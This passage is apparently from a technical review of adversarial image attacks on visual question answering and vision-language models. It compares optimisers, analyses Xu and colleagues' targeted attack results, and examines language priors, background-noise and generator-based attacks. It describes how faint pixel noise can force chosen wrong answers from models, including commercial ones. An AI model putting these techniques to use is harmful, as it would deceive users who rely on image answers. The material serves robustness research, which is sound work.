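The substitution also changes the step sizes. A small change in $w$ moves the pixel by $2x(255-x)/255$ times that change. This factor is 127.5 for a mid-grey value and only 9.8 for a value of 250, so equal steps in $w$ move very bright or very dark pixels much less than mid-grey ones. A given learning rate therefore has a different effect in the two attacks, which is another reason for caution about the comparison between them.

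Most later attacks clip the image as they update it. *SGHA-Attack* (2026), a targeted attack on VLMs, clips it to both the noise budget and the valid pixel range after every step. Updates that use only the sign of the current gradient also avoid the conflict between clipping and stored momentum.

### Attacks that use only the sign of the gradient

When the attacker wants to lower a loss with gradient $g_t$, these attacks share one update:

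$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\big[x_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_t)\big]$$

The clipping keeps every pixel value within $B$ of its original. An untargeted attack adds the step instead. The main versions differ in the start, the number of steps and the choice of $\alpha$:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size $B$ from the original image.
- Iterative FGSM takes $T$ steps of size $B/T$, so it cannot leave the budget. It computes a new gradient at each step.
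- Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually starts at a random point within the budget. Because it clips after each step, the steps can be larger than $B/T$.
- Momentum FGSM takes the sign of a decaying sum of past gradients, after scaling each gradient to the same total size.
- Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, adjusts the step size during the run. It starts with large steps and checks its progress at intervals. If too few steps have improved the loss, or the best result has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far.

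Sign steps fit an l-infinity budget because that budget limits each pixel value separately. For a small change to the image, the loss changes by roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of the gradient times the change. Moving one value doesn't reduce how far another can move, so by this estimate the loss falls most when each value moves by the full $B$ in the direction that lowers it.

Under an RMSE budget, by contrast, a large change to one value leaves less of the budget for the others. Suppose an image has only two values, with gradients of 0.9 and 0.1. Changing both by 8 gives an RMSE of 8 and lowers the loss by about 8.0. Changing them by 11.2 and 1.2, in proportion to their gradients, gives the same RMSE but lowers the loss by about 10.2. An l-infinity budget of 8 would not allow the 11.2 change, and changing both values by 8 would be the best option.

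To a first approximation, the best single step under the 2018 attack's budget is proportional to the gradient. Adam's first step instead has the same size everywhere, like a sign step. Its advantage over SGD therefore probably came from the size of its steps, not from a better direction. A gradient step rescaled to a fixed length would have been a natural alternative to compare with Adam. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks on image classifiers, ranked a method of this kind called DDN first under Euclidean distance, which orders perturbations the same way as RMSE.

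Near the end of a run, sign steps can keep the image jumping around a good solution. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains this by rewriting the sign update as ordinary gradient descent with a separate learning rate of $\alpha/|g|$ for each pixel value. This rate grows without limit as the gradient approaches zero. In the paper's tests of iterative FGSM, with images computed on one classifier and tried on another, the success rate fell from 37.1% with 2 steps to 15.5% with 20.

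Tao and colleagues attribute the drop to overshooting, but the images may also have become too closely fitted to the first classifier, on which iterative FGSM still succeeded 99.7% of the time with 10 steps. Their remedy, which lets each pixel's learning rate shrink but never grow, raised momentum FGSM's success rate on the second classifier from 36.3% to 41.3%.

Most attacks on VLMs inherited sign steps from this work on classifiers. Tao and colleagues point out that four successive attacks on image-text models, from Co-Attack to SA-AET, changed the loss and the data augmentation but still used PGD. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), which tested two VLMs on visual question answering, chose PGD partly because it is a widely adopted standard and makes results comparable. Sign steps are also convenient because $\alpha$ is a number of grey levels and needs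 no adjustment when the loss changes scale.

Later attacks have continued to use Adam, including two on VQA models, *Attend and Attack* and *Mimic and Fool*. For attacks on three recent VLMs, *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) used Adam for 1,000 steps and found a learning rate of 0.001 best among five candidates. *VIP* (2025) used the same rate for up to 1,500 steps. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of a grey level per step, compared with a full grey level in the 2018 attack. The raw gradient is also still in use. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) steps along it without rescaling and then clips to the budget.

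### Comparisons between the optimisers

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of optimisers on VLMs in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. Their attack uses three accessible image encoders to change an image so that its features resemble those of a chosen target image. They then show the changed image to commercial models and have a language model judge whether the models' descriptions match the target. They ran the attack on 100 images with three optimisers, changing nothing else in the method.

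| Optimiser | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 95% | 78% | 29% |
| Momentum FGSM | 93% | 91% | 20% |
| PGD with Adam steps | 95% | 86% | 28% |

No optimiser is best on all three models. With 100 images, a gap of a few points may be chance, and only the 13-point gap between iterative and momentum FGSM on Gemini looks substantial. The 29% on Claude also seems to come from a run with a different step size. In other tests in the paper, the settings that gave 95% and 78% reached 26% on Claude, slightly less than Adam. Li and colleagues conclude that their method does not depend on the optimiser, and the figures mostly support this. However, the figures measure transfer to hidden models, where a lower loss on the accessible encoders does not necessarily make the attack more successful. A white-box attack like Xu and colleagues' could depend more on the optimiser.

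An attack labelled "Adam" may not use Adam's full update. Li and colleagues keep the size of Adam's step and clip the result, but *V-Attack* (2025) has a variant called "PGD (ADAM)" that takes only the step's sign. The running average of squared gradients appears only in the denominator $\sqrt{\hat v_t}+s$, which is always positive, so it cannot affect the sign, and the variant is a form of momentum FGSM.

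*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that passes an Adam-like step through a smooth squashing function to attack image classifiers. Every attack had 10 steps and an l-infinity budget of 16/255. On the classifier that supplied the gradients, the Adam-like method succeeded on 99.7% of images and momentum FGSM on 99.9%. Averaged over 13 models and defences, including that classifier, the Adam-like method succeeded on 36.3% and momentum FGSM on 38.3%, so Adam's scaling brought no gain here.

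Cinà and colleagues included Auto-PGD in a much larger test of 102 implementations of 20 attacks. Each attack could make up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, the equivalent of 1,000 ordinary steps. An attack scores 100 if it always matches the smallest successful perturbation that any of the attacks found. Under l-infinity distance on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 97.5 and iterative FGSM 94.6. Single-step FGSM scored 62.9 and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses Adam, 62.5.

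That low score doesn't isolate Adam's effect, because the Carlini-Wagner attack has to use part of its allotted computation to search for the weight between distance and loss. The features shared by the leading attacks are better evidence. Nearly all of these attacks separated step size from gradient size, and none of the top-ranked ones kept a fixed step size. Only a few used Adam or momentum. Adam meets the first condition and partly meets the second when gradients shrink or change sign, which may be why it worked well for Xu and colleagues.

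### How a weak attack makes a model look robust

A successful attack proves that a harmful image exists within the budget, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists, because the optimiser may have missed it. A model's accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on its accuracy against the best possible attack.

Wang and colleagues attacked the same classifier under the same budget with two versions of FGSM. The single-step version succeeded on 49.2% of the images and the iterative version on 99.6%. A tester who used only the single-step attack would have concluded that the classifier withstood about half of all attempts.

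The number of steps matters for VLMs too. *V-Attack* scores each answer to a question about an altered object as 1 if it names the attacker's object, 0 if it names the real one and 0.5 otherwise. On LLaVA, the average score rose from 0.32 with 50 steps to 0.50 with 300, then fell to 0.46 with 500.

Auto-PGD is now common in robustness tests of VLMs. In *SmoothShift* (2026), it cut LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the VQA v2 dataset from 76.4% to 36.3% with a budget of 2/255, and to 30.3% with 4/255. Even these figures may overstate the model's robustness. In *VEAttack* (2025), a single Auto-PGD attack left a VLM with scores of 13.1, 9.5 and 8.1 on three benchmarks, while an ensemble of attacks left it with 3.1, 1.2 and 0.0. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly uses both a single 100-step Auto-PGD attack and a stronger Auto-PGD ensemble.

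A good algorithm can still perform badly in a particular implementation. Cinà and colleagues ran two versions of Auto-PGD on ImageNet classifiers under l-infinity distance. The original code, which used a cross-entropy loss, scored 39.1, while a version from another library, which used a loss based on differences between logits, scored 97. On CIFAR-10, a third version did badly because it defaulted to five random starts instead of one. The extra runs used up the allowance, and restarts help only if each run is still long enough.

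Each run of the 2018 attack can take up to 1,000 steps, which Cinà and colleagues consider enough for attacks on classifiers to converge. Its failures are therefore better evidence of a real obstacle than those of a ten-step attack, but they don't prove that no suitable image exists.

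## What the attack achieved on two VQA models

Xu and colleagues tested the attack on three sets of cases. Each case consists of an image, a question and a target answer. The Gold set has 100 hand-picked cases. VQA-A combines 6,000 question-answer pairs with the same five images, and VQA-B combines ten pairs with 5,000 images. The images came from the VQA validation set, and every target was one of the 2,861 answers on both models' answer lists.

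Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model's top answer was exactly the target. They also measured the probability the model assigned to the target, because the top answer out of 3,000 can still have a low probability. They reasoned that a user who saw a low probability beside an answer might suspect tampering.

### The Gold set

The test used 100 random images, each paired with a sensible question that both MCB and N2NMN answered correctly. Images for which no such question was found were replaced. The attack's target was a wrong answer that still suited the question, such as "red" for the color of a green traffic light.

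The attack succeeded in all 100 cases against both models, which nearly always gave the target answer a probability above 0.7. With 100 successes in 100 cases, the true success rate for cases chosen in the same way is above about 97%, at 95% confidence. Using only plausible answers as targets made the attack easier, but the test was also harder because the noise always had to displace a correct answer. The paper's version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, used for comparison, also succeeded every time, so the two attacks can't be distinguished by their success rates on the Gold set.

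### Six thousand targets on five images

Half of the VQA-A targets are popular and half are rare. Xu and colleagues first dropped any answer that occurred fewer than three times with its question, because many of these were typing errors such as "kitten" for "kitchen". For the popular half, they then took the 1,000 most frequent questions in the training data and the three most frequent answers to each. For the rare half, they took the 1,000 least frequent questions and the three least frequent answers to each.

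| Image | MCB, 2018 attack | MCB, comparison attack | N2NMN, 2018 attack | N2NMN, comparison attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.67% | 94.10% | 94.25% | 93.82% |
| 2 | 94.78% | 94.28% | 94.53% | 93.78% |
| 3 | 94.97% | 94.27% | 95.57% | 95.02% |
| 4 | 95.02% | 94.52% | 95.80% | 95.08% |
| 5 | 95.15% | 94.78% | 96.15% | 95.37% |

The 2017 version of the work reports success rates separately for the two halves of the targets. The 2018 attack succeeded on about 98% of the popular targets and 90% to 94% of the rare ones.

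These rates could be too high, because Xu and colleagues did not make sure that each target was wrong for its image. Some targets may have been the model's answer before the attack added any noise. At most 2,000 of the 6,000 targets could have succeeded without noise, because each question has three different targets and the model gives only one answer to the original image. The lowest rate for the 2018 attack, 94.25%, is 5,655 successes. If 2,000 of those needed no noise, the attack still succeeded on 3,655 of the other 4,000 targets, or 91%.

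Exact matching, however, lowers the success rates. For one question the target was "to left", and both models answered "left", which counted as a failure. On another image, N2NMN answered "military" when the target was "navy". Xu and colleagues therefore call their success rates conservative. They don't report how many failures were near misses, but only about 5% of the attacks failed, so a looser matching rule could add at most about 5 percentage points.

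Exact matching is harder to justify when a model writes its answers freely. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026), which attacks the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, asks the model four separate questions about each altered image and uses another language model to score the responses. The scoring model can accept "left" for "to left", but it can also make mistakes.

Most targets worked on either all five images or none. On MCB, 5,604 of the 6,000 targets worked on all five, 228 worked on none, and the other 168 worked on some images but not others. Xu and colleagues concluded that success depends mainly on the target and much less on the image. This fits the MCB results well, since the success rates for the five images are within half a percentage point of each other. The rates vary more on N2NMN, by almost two points overall, and the rate for rare targets rises from 90.0% on the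 first image to 93.8% on the fifth.

### Ten targets on five thousand images

Xu and colleagues used VQA-B to check the same conclusion with many more images and far fewer targets. They drew five popular and five rare pairs at random. Against each model, nine of the ten pairs succeeded on every image and one failed. The pair that failed differed between the models.

The attack never made MCB answer "playing wii" when asked why a girl was standing in the middle of a room with something in each hand. MCB mostly answered "yes". The attack also failed to make N2NMN answer "japan" to "Who manufactured this plane?", though the 2017 version of the paper records one image on which it did. N2NMN mostly answered "china". Each question-answer pair worked against the other model on all 5,000 images, so neither target is impossible for VQA models in general.

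The 50,000 cases cover only ten targets, so the 90% success rate is a rough figure. One of the ten is also a weak test, because the target for "Is it raining?" was "no", which is right for most photographs and probably what the models already answered. Pairs such as "What room is this?" and "bathroom" are more convincing, because few random photographs show a bathroom. The 5,000 images, with almost no exceptions, are strong evidence on the narrower question of whether the choice of image matters.

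### The lead over the Carlini-Wagner attack

Xu and colleagues present their method as more effective than the Carlini-Wagner attack. In VQA-A it has the higher success rate for every image and both models, but by only 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points, or 22 to 47 extra targets out of 6,000. Nearly all of the gain comes from rare targets. Xu and colleagues put the lead on these at 1 to 2 points, but their table shows 0.6 to 1.5.

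Even this small advantage may come partly from the setup. The comparison attack puts a fixed weight of 0.1 on distance, so it moves further from the original only if each extra unit cuts the rival answer's lead by more than 0.1 logits. The 2018 attack has no distance penalty below 18. Some targets may need a long move that gains little per unit, which only the 2018 attack would make. The binary search in the original Carlini-Wagner attack could have recovered some of these targets.

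The clear difference is in the target's probability, which the 2018 attack raised much further in all the sets. This is probably due in large part to the comparison attack having no margin $\kappa$. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe images made without a margin as "only just classified as the target class". The experiment shows the value of continuing to optimize after the attack first succeeds, but it is much weaker evidence that the new objective is better than a Carlini-Wagner attack with a margin.

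### Whether N2NMN is harder to fool

Xu and colleagues also conclude that N2NMN is slightly more resilient than MCB. They base this mostly on the probability of the target answer, which ended up lower on N2NMN, especially for rare targets.

In VQA-A, the 2018 attack succeeded slightly more often against N2NMN than against MCB, with rates of 95.3% and 94.9% over all 30,000 cases. Its success rate was higher against N2NMN on three of the five images, and on all five for popular targets. N2NMN had fewer targets that failed on every image (158, against 228 for MCB) but more that worked on some images and not on others (306, against 168).

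Another possible explanation for the target's lower probability on N2NMN is that the model may spread its probability over more answers, even when the image is unaltered. It would help to compare the probabilities that the two models give to correct answers on the original images, or to compare the target's probability after raising it as far as possible on both models. A further result does favour N2NMN, since the attack succeeded less often on it when the target was the wrong kind of answer for the question.

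It is also unclear how much the rates would vary if someone repeated the experiment, because the table in Xu and colleagues' paper has no measure of spread. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* reports averages and standard deviations over four runs, and it found far larger differences between models than the one between MCB and N2NMN. Its targeted attack succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger budgets but only about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision. By comparison, MCB and N2NMN are about equally easy to fool.

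The later rates also show that attacks on question answering models do not usually reach success rates near 95%. Tao and colleagues wrote in 2026 that white-box attacks on VQA still perform poorly compared with attacks on image classifiers. By VQA they mean models that write open-ended answers, whereas MCB and N2NMN are classifiers.

### What happened to the attention maps

Xu and colleagues compared the two models' attention maps before and after the attack for a few Gold images. For one question about a traffic sign, both models put most of their weight on the stop sign in the original photograph. In the altered one, the weight moved to a nearby street sign and the models answered that it was a one-way sign. Xu and colleagues suggest that the street sign could pass for a one-way sign because both are long rectangular metal plates. They report that attention moved away from the region needed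 for the right answer in most of their examples, and conclude that the noise can fool both the attention and the classifier that follows it.

Noise too faint to notice moved the attention map, and one clear case of this is enough to show that attention offers no guarantee against such noise. A handful of cases is too few to establish how often this happens. They also can't establish whether the moved map caused the wrong answer, because the noise alters the region features as well as the attention weights. An experiment could separate the two effects by running the model with the original weights and altered features, then with the altered weights and original features. If the first combination still produced "one way", the change in the features would be enough to cause that answer, and the shift of attention would be a side effect.

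Later work makes the side effect plausible. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) computes its noise using only the vision encoder, which turns the image into features. The noise still blurred or redistributed the attention maps inside the language models of five VLMs. *XSPA* (2026), which changes only pixels along an X shape, finds similar shifts in heatmaps of the regions that drive a model's output, for both large animals and small objects such as stop signs.

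The 2018 cases also lack a comparison with ordinary noise, which might move an attention map too. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) includes a similar control for OpenVLA, a model that steers a robot from camera images and instructions. Random patches in the corner of the image left the model's attention largely stable, while patches computed by the attack drew most of it. This supports the reading of Xu and colleagues, though the test used a visible patch in a fixed corner rather than faint noise over the whole image.

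Attention maps are a poor guide to a model's answer even without an attack. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), people judged whether a VQA model would answer correctly, and were right 57.18% of the time without the attention map and 56.87% with it. This was partly because a model can attend to the relevant region and still give a wrong answer. An attack may therefore change the answer without changing the map.

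### Changing the scene instead of the pixels

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, attacked a VQA model to find out whether an attacker needs control over individual pixels. They placed a differentiable renderer between CLEVR scenes and the model, so the attack could change the physical properties of a scene and the renderer would produce the pixels.

The properties were the lighting, the material of the objects, and the surface normals (the direction each point of a surface faces). The model, IEP, is modular like N2NMN and chooses among 32 answers. Zeng and colleagues took 100 images, each with three questions that the model had answered correctly. They ran an untargeted attack using iterative FGSM, limited to 120 steps and a change of at most 18 grey levels to any pixel value.

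The last column of the table converts their measure of visibility to an RMSE distance on the scale from 0 to 255.

| What the attack could change | Success rate | RMSE distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 0.4 |
| Surface normals | 77.67% | 1.5 |
| Lighting | 49.67% | 1.6 |
| Material | 19.00% | 1.2 |
| All three physical properties | 82.67% | 1.5 |

When it could change any pixel, the attack fooled this modular network on all 300 questions with very little noise. This is further evidence that a modular design does not protect a model, and it comes from the kind of reasoning task that researchers designed such networks for. The distance of 0.4 calls for some caution because an 8-bit image stores only whole grey levels, so rounding could remove part of such a small change.

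The physical attacks were weaker because one change to the lighting or material alters many pixels together, and the attacker cannot choose them separately. Surface normals are the exception because the renderer stores one for every pixel, so altering them is nearly as flexible as altering the pixels themselves. To match those changes, a real object would have to be resurfaced point by point. The lighting attack, at 49.67%, is closer to something that could happen in front of a camera. On an object classification task, Zeng and colleagues also tried computing an altered image first and then searching for a scene that would render to it. This failed on all 255 images for both networks they tested.

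The 82.67% is not comparable with the 95% of Xu and colleagues, whose attack was targeted and involved 3,000 possible answers instead of 32. Zeng and colleagues noticed that the attacked model sometimes answered "no" when asked about an object's shape, which is surprising because the question alone should have ruled that answer out.

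## Answers that image noise could not force

The 2018 attack failed on about 5% of its targets, mostly the same ones for every image. Xu and colleagues trace these failures to the language prior, a VQA model's tendency to favour answers that suit the question, whatever the image shows.

Their main example is the question "What animal is next to the man?" with the target "partly". None of the attacks they tried could make MCB give that answer. After the 2018 attack, these were the model's five most probable answers:

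| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| yes | 4.2% |
| middle | 4.1% |
| on wall | 4.0% |
| left | 3.1% |
| background | 2.5% |

The other 82% of the probability is spread over the rest of the list, and Xu and colleagues call the model "confused". The loss function may have contributed to this spread. If the attack cannot raise the target's probability, the rival term lowers the probability of one leading answer after another until none stands out.

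None of the five answers is an animal, so the noise drove the model away from suitable answers, but not to the target. Something similar happened with the question "Why is the man wearing a head covering?" and the target "navy". On the original images, the models gave answers such as "safety" and "protection". After the attack, MCB answered "yes" on three of the five images and N2NMN on four. A low success rate for absurd targets therefore doesn't mean the model kept giving sensible answers.

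### Mismatched questions and answers

Xu and colleagues then deliberately chose unsuitable targets. They took 100 questions beginning with "What color", "What animal", "Is", "How many" or "Where", and gave each one an answer from another group, such as "silver" for a "How many" question. They ran the attack for each question on five images, for a total of 500 attempts per model.

| Attack | MCB | N2NMN |
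|---|---|---|
| 2018 attack | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner version | 6.8% | 3.8% |

The same attack had succeeded about 95% of the time on both models when the targets came from real question-answer pairs. A drop that large leaves little doubt that the match between question and answer affects whether the attack succeeds.

The differences within the table are much less certain. The 2018 attack succeeded 39 times on MCB and 23 times on N2NMN, but the five images share the same 100 targets. If most targets work on all five images or on none, as they did in the larger test, the gap of 16 successes comes from three or four targets. The 2018 attack's lead over the Carlini-Wagner version could come from a single target on each model.

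### Answers the models already give

To see which answers a question allows, Xu and colleagues asked both models "What sport is this?" about 5,000 photographs from the VQA validation set. They counted how often each answer came up, then attacked one image with each answer in turn as the target.

For this question and image, noise could force every answer that the model had given at least once for an ordinary photograph, raising each to a probability above 0.1. More frequent answers tended to reach higher probabilities, though the relation was loose.

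Xu and colleagues also infer that N2NMN offers an attacker fewer usable targets than MCB, because it gave fewer different answers. Many of MCB's answers had nothing to do with sport. The inference holds only if noise cannot force an answer that no photograph produces. The study doesn't test this assumption, because its plots leave out all such answers. The mismatched pairs make the assumption plausible, but a single question and a single image are a weak basis for comparing two models.

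### How the question narrows the answers

The attacker can change the image features but not the question features, and many VQA models multiply the two. N2NMN's *describe* module, which Hu and colleagues use for questions about visual appearance, is a clear example. It computes the answer scores as

$$y = W_1^T\,(v \odot q)$$

where $v$ is a summary of the attended part of the image, $q$ is a vector computed from the question's words, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. If an entry of $q$ is 0.01, raising the matching entry of $v$ by 10 changes the product by only 0.1. An answer that depends on such entries is hard to raise through the image. The attacker can still weaken the entries that the question lets through, which would bring the scores closer together, as in the "partly" case. MCB combines its features in a more complicated way, but it also multiplies image numbers by question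 numbers.

In N2NMN the question also selects the modules. Xu and colleagues suggest that this filters out irrelevant answers more effectively than MCB's fixed network does. The modules *exist* and *count* have the same structure but separate weights, and they receive only an attention map:

$$y = W^T \tilde a$$

Here $\tilde a$ is the map flattened into a list of numbers, with its largest and smallest values appended. The output has a score for every answer on the list, including "red". But if *count* is trained only on questions with numerical answers, "red" is never correct, and every training step lowers its score. Image noise can change the map but not the weights, so it would have to produce a map for which these weights give "red" the highest score.

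Chaturvedi and Garain (2019), in *Mimic and Fool*, provide a separate measure of N2NMN's language prior. They compared the model's answers to 5,208 image-question pairs with its answers to the same questions about a completely black image. The answer was the same in 1,707 cases (33%). When the answer changed, it could still suit the question. One "How many" answer went from "4" to "1", and the answer to "What type of place is this?" went from "school" to "kitchen". An unrelated photograph of food gave almost the same count, 1,713. Some of this agreement is chance, especially on yes-or-no questions. There is no matching figure for MCB.

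The failures could also come from the distance limit, which Xu and colleagues kept at 20 in all their experiments. Running the attack on the mismatched pairs without this limit would help separate the two explanations. If the attack still could not force the answer "partly", the cause would probably be how the model combines the question with the image.

### Noise in the background only

Chaturvedi and Garain (2020), in *Attacking vqa systems via adversarial background noise*, compared targets that suit the question with targets that don't. Their attack is targeted and changes only the background pixels. In symbols, the altered image is

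$$I^{adv} = I^{ori} + M \odot \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the noise and the mask $M$ is 1 on the background and 0 elsewhere. In the same-category setting, the target is of the same kind as the model's original answer, such as another shape. In the different-category setting, it is of another kind, such as a material in reply to a question about shape.

They attacked N2NMN and the MAC (memory, attention and composition) network. The MAC network reasons in several steps and keeps intermediate results in a memory. According to *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (2018), it then joins the final memory to the question features and passes both through a classifier. Unlike N2NMN, it uses the same classifier for every question.

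*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016), a dataset of rendered objects, suits this comparison because the answers within each family of questions are roughly equally frequent. The objects come in three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colors. A model that saw only the question scored close to what random guessing within the right category would give, which is 33.3% on shape, 50% on size and on material, and 12.5% on color. A CLEVR question therefore reveals the kind of answer required but almost nothing about which answer of that kind is correct. As a result, the language prior works at full strength against different-category attacks but hardly affects same-category ones.

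The CLEVR results come from 1,000 image-question pairs:

| Setting | N2NMN | MAC network |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | 100% | 100% |
| Different category | 22.3% | 73.9% |

The same-category score was perfect even though the noise left the objects themselves untouched. Background noise can still affect how the model represents an object, because a convolutional network computes each region's features partly from the surrounding pixels. The noise can also shift the model's attention. In one example from the paper's supplementary material, the noise changed both models' answer from "no" to "yes" on a question about whether any big red matte things were visible.

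In one successful different-category attack, the MAC network was asked how many things were metal cylinders or metal blocks, and its answer changed from "2" to "red". In another, N2NMN described the shape of a big matte object as "metal". When a question asked for a color and the target was "cube", N2NMN answered "cylinder", which is a miss under exact matching even though the noise had pushed the model into the target's category. The 22.3% is therefore a lower limit on how often the attack produced an answer of the wrong kind.

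N2NMN's separate answer modules would explain much of its advantage over the MAC network, because image noise cannot change which module N2NMN uses. In the MAC network's classifier, the question features add a fixed amount to the inputs of the first layer, which a large enough change in the memory can outweigh. The same weights score colors, numbers and shapes, so an image that produces a strong signal for "red" might do so even when the answer should be a number.

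If this explanation is right, noise should move an answer between color, shape and material more easily than from a number to a color, because N2NMN's *describe* module can answer questions about all three. The two N2NMN examples from CLEVR fit this, since one moved from shape to material and the other from color to shape. Success rates for each pair of categories would be a proper test. The barrier is not absolute, because on an ordinary photograph N2NMN changed its answer to "How many people are in the photo?" from "1" to "brown".

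However, modules cannot be the main reason for the 2018 attack's failures. MCB has no question-specific modules, yet it resisted 92% of the mismatched targets, far more than the MAC network did. The experiments differ in their images, attack methods and answer lists, and any of these may matter. MCB also multiplies the question and image features, while the MAC network's classifier takes them side by side, which may let the image affect the answer more freely. Training both models on the same data and attacking them in the same way would help explain the difference.

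Chaturvedi (2022) concludes in *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Systems*, the thesis that includes this work, that a little background noise easily fools VQA models in both settings. This conclusion fits the MAC network well for different-category targets, but not N2NMN, which resisted more than three quarters of those targets on CLEVR.

The language prior does not explain all of the attack's failures. On SHAPES, a small dataset of simple figures, the attack succeeded against N2NMN 68.9% of the time. Both "yes" and "no" are plausible answers to SHAPES questions such as "is a blue shape right of a triangle?", so something else must have limited the attack, perhaps the restriction to background pixels.

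### Whether a language prior is a defence

An attacker seldom needs an absurd answer. A false "yes" to a question about a stop sign is as plausible an answer as a true one. The language prior offered no protection against plausible answers in two tests. The 2018 attack succeeded on every plausible target in the Gold set, and the background attack succeeded on every same-category target in CLEVR.

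An absurd answer would also do less harm, because a user who asked for a number and was told "red" would notice the error. Later attacks on VLMs mostly aim for plausible answers. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* shows a model describing a military tank as an ambulance. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* replaces the main object with another and then asks what the main object is, so the target answer always fits the question.

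*Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) goes further by changing one detail and leaving the rest alone. In its examples, GPT-4 gives the attacker's answer when asked which animal is watching a device on a desk, or what color a coat is, but still correctly answers an unrelated question about the same image. A user who asked a few other questions might notice nothing wrong.

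The language prior doesn't protect the correct answer either. In the "partly" case, the attacker missed the target but still left the model without a usable answer, which is enough for someone who only wants the system to fail. The low probabilities make this failure easier to detect, since a system could refuse to answer when no option exceeds, say, 10%. That rule would not have caught the successful attacks on the Gold set, where the target's probability was nearly always far higher.

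Deliberately strengthening the prior would reduce accuracy, because the model would rely more on the question and less on the image. Image noise cannot affect a model that gets no image as input, but the one that Agrawal and colleagues built was right only about half the time. A filter that only excludes answers of the wrong kind would reduce accuracy less, but the attacker could still target any plausible wrong answer.

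Models that write their own text may lack even the protection against absurd answers. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that steers such models towards fixed sentences such as "I am sorry", although it alters the text input as well as the image.

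## Attacking attention and image features instead of the answer

The 2018 attack scores each image by the model's answer, so one run produces noise for one question. An attacker can instead target the image features or the attention map that a VQA model often computes before answering. Image features are the more convenient target because most models compute them before using the question.

### Attend and Attack

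*Attend and Attack* (Sharma, Kalra and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to generate the noise. It uses Adam to update the network's weights, whereas the 2018 attack uses Adam to update the pixels of each image. Once trained, the network needs only one pass for each image and question, while the 2018 attack needs at least 50 updates.

Their target was a VQA model called Show, Ask, Attend and Answer, whose weights stayed fixed. This model computes image features on a 14 × 14 grid and an attention weight for each cell. The generator receives the features multiplied by these weights. Its four layers then enlarge the grid by factors of 2, 2, 2 and 4, which gives a noise map of 448 × 448 pixels. Training minimises

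$$\lVert N \rVert - \lambda\, L_{CE}\big(h(I + N, Q),\, A^*\big)$$

where $N$ is the noise, $h$ the VQA model and $A^*$ the correct answer. The first term keeps the noise small, the second drives the model away from the correct answer, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The attack is therefore untargeted.

Despite the paper's title, this loss has no attention term. The attention weights only give the generator information about which regions the model relied on. The generator seems to use that information, since most of the noise in the published example falls on those regions. However, Sharma and colleagues did not train a second generator on unweighted features, so their results don't show how much the attention weights helped.

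The table gives the model's accuracy in percent for each type of question.

| Attack | Yes/no | Number | Color | Other | Overall | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 31.7 | 62.3 | 41.2 | 61.1 | – |
| FGSM | 65.0 | 30.0 | 45.4 | 35.0 | 47.9 | 13.2 |
| Iterative FGSM | 60.0 | 24.3 | 34.4 | 26.4 | 40.8 | 20.3 |
| Momentum FGSM | 60.7 | 25.0 | 35.5 | 27.1 | 41.6 | 19.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 65.1 | 31.5 | 38.2 | 39.6 | 48.9 | 12.1 |
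| Trained generator | 37.0 | 30.9 | 12.8 | 36.6 | 33.4 | 27.7 |

The generator's lead comes entirely from yes/no and color questions. On the other two types, iterative FGSM lowered the score more. The overall column also doesn't fit the rest of the table. For the "None" and "Carlini-Wagner" rows to average to their printed overall scores, color questions would have to make up nearly half of the data and yes/no questions most of the rest. With that mix, the generator would have lowered the model's overall score by about 35 points, not 27.7.

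Sharma and colleagues also proposed a score that penalises noise, the effectiveness-to-noise ratio (ENR). It divides the relative fall in accuracy by the mean squared noise:

$$\mathrm{ENR} = \frac{\text{fall in accuracy} \,/\, \text{original accuracy}}{E\big[(I' - I)^2\big]}$$

Their generator-based attack scores 0.454/0.0048, or about 94.6, and the Carlini-Wagner version 0.199/0.2, or about 1.0. Most of this gap comes from the noise, which differs by a factor of about 42, while the fall in accuracy differs by a factor of only 2.3. Squaring the noise widens the gap, which would be about 15-fold instead of 95-fold with the RMSE in the denominator. A ratio like this can also favour useless attacks, since one that lowered accuracy by 1% of its original value with a mean squared noise of 0.00001 would score 1,000.

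The noise levels of the baselines are a bigger problem. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the paper's formulas require, a mean squared noise of 0.2 is an RMSE of 114 grey levels. The three FGSM attacks, at about 0.68, would have an RMSE of about 210, enough to ruin any photograph. The generator's 0.0048 is about 18, close to the limit in the 2018 attack. For an image with values spread evenly between black and white, even the largest possible change has a mean square of only 0.58, which is below the FGSM figure, so the reported figures may use a different scale.

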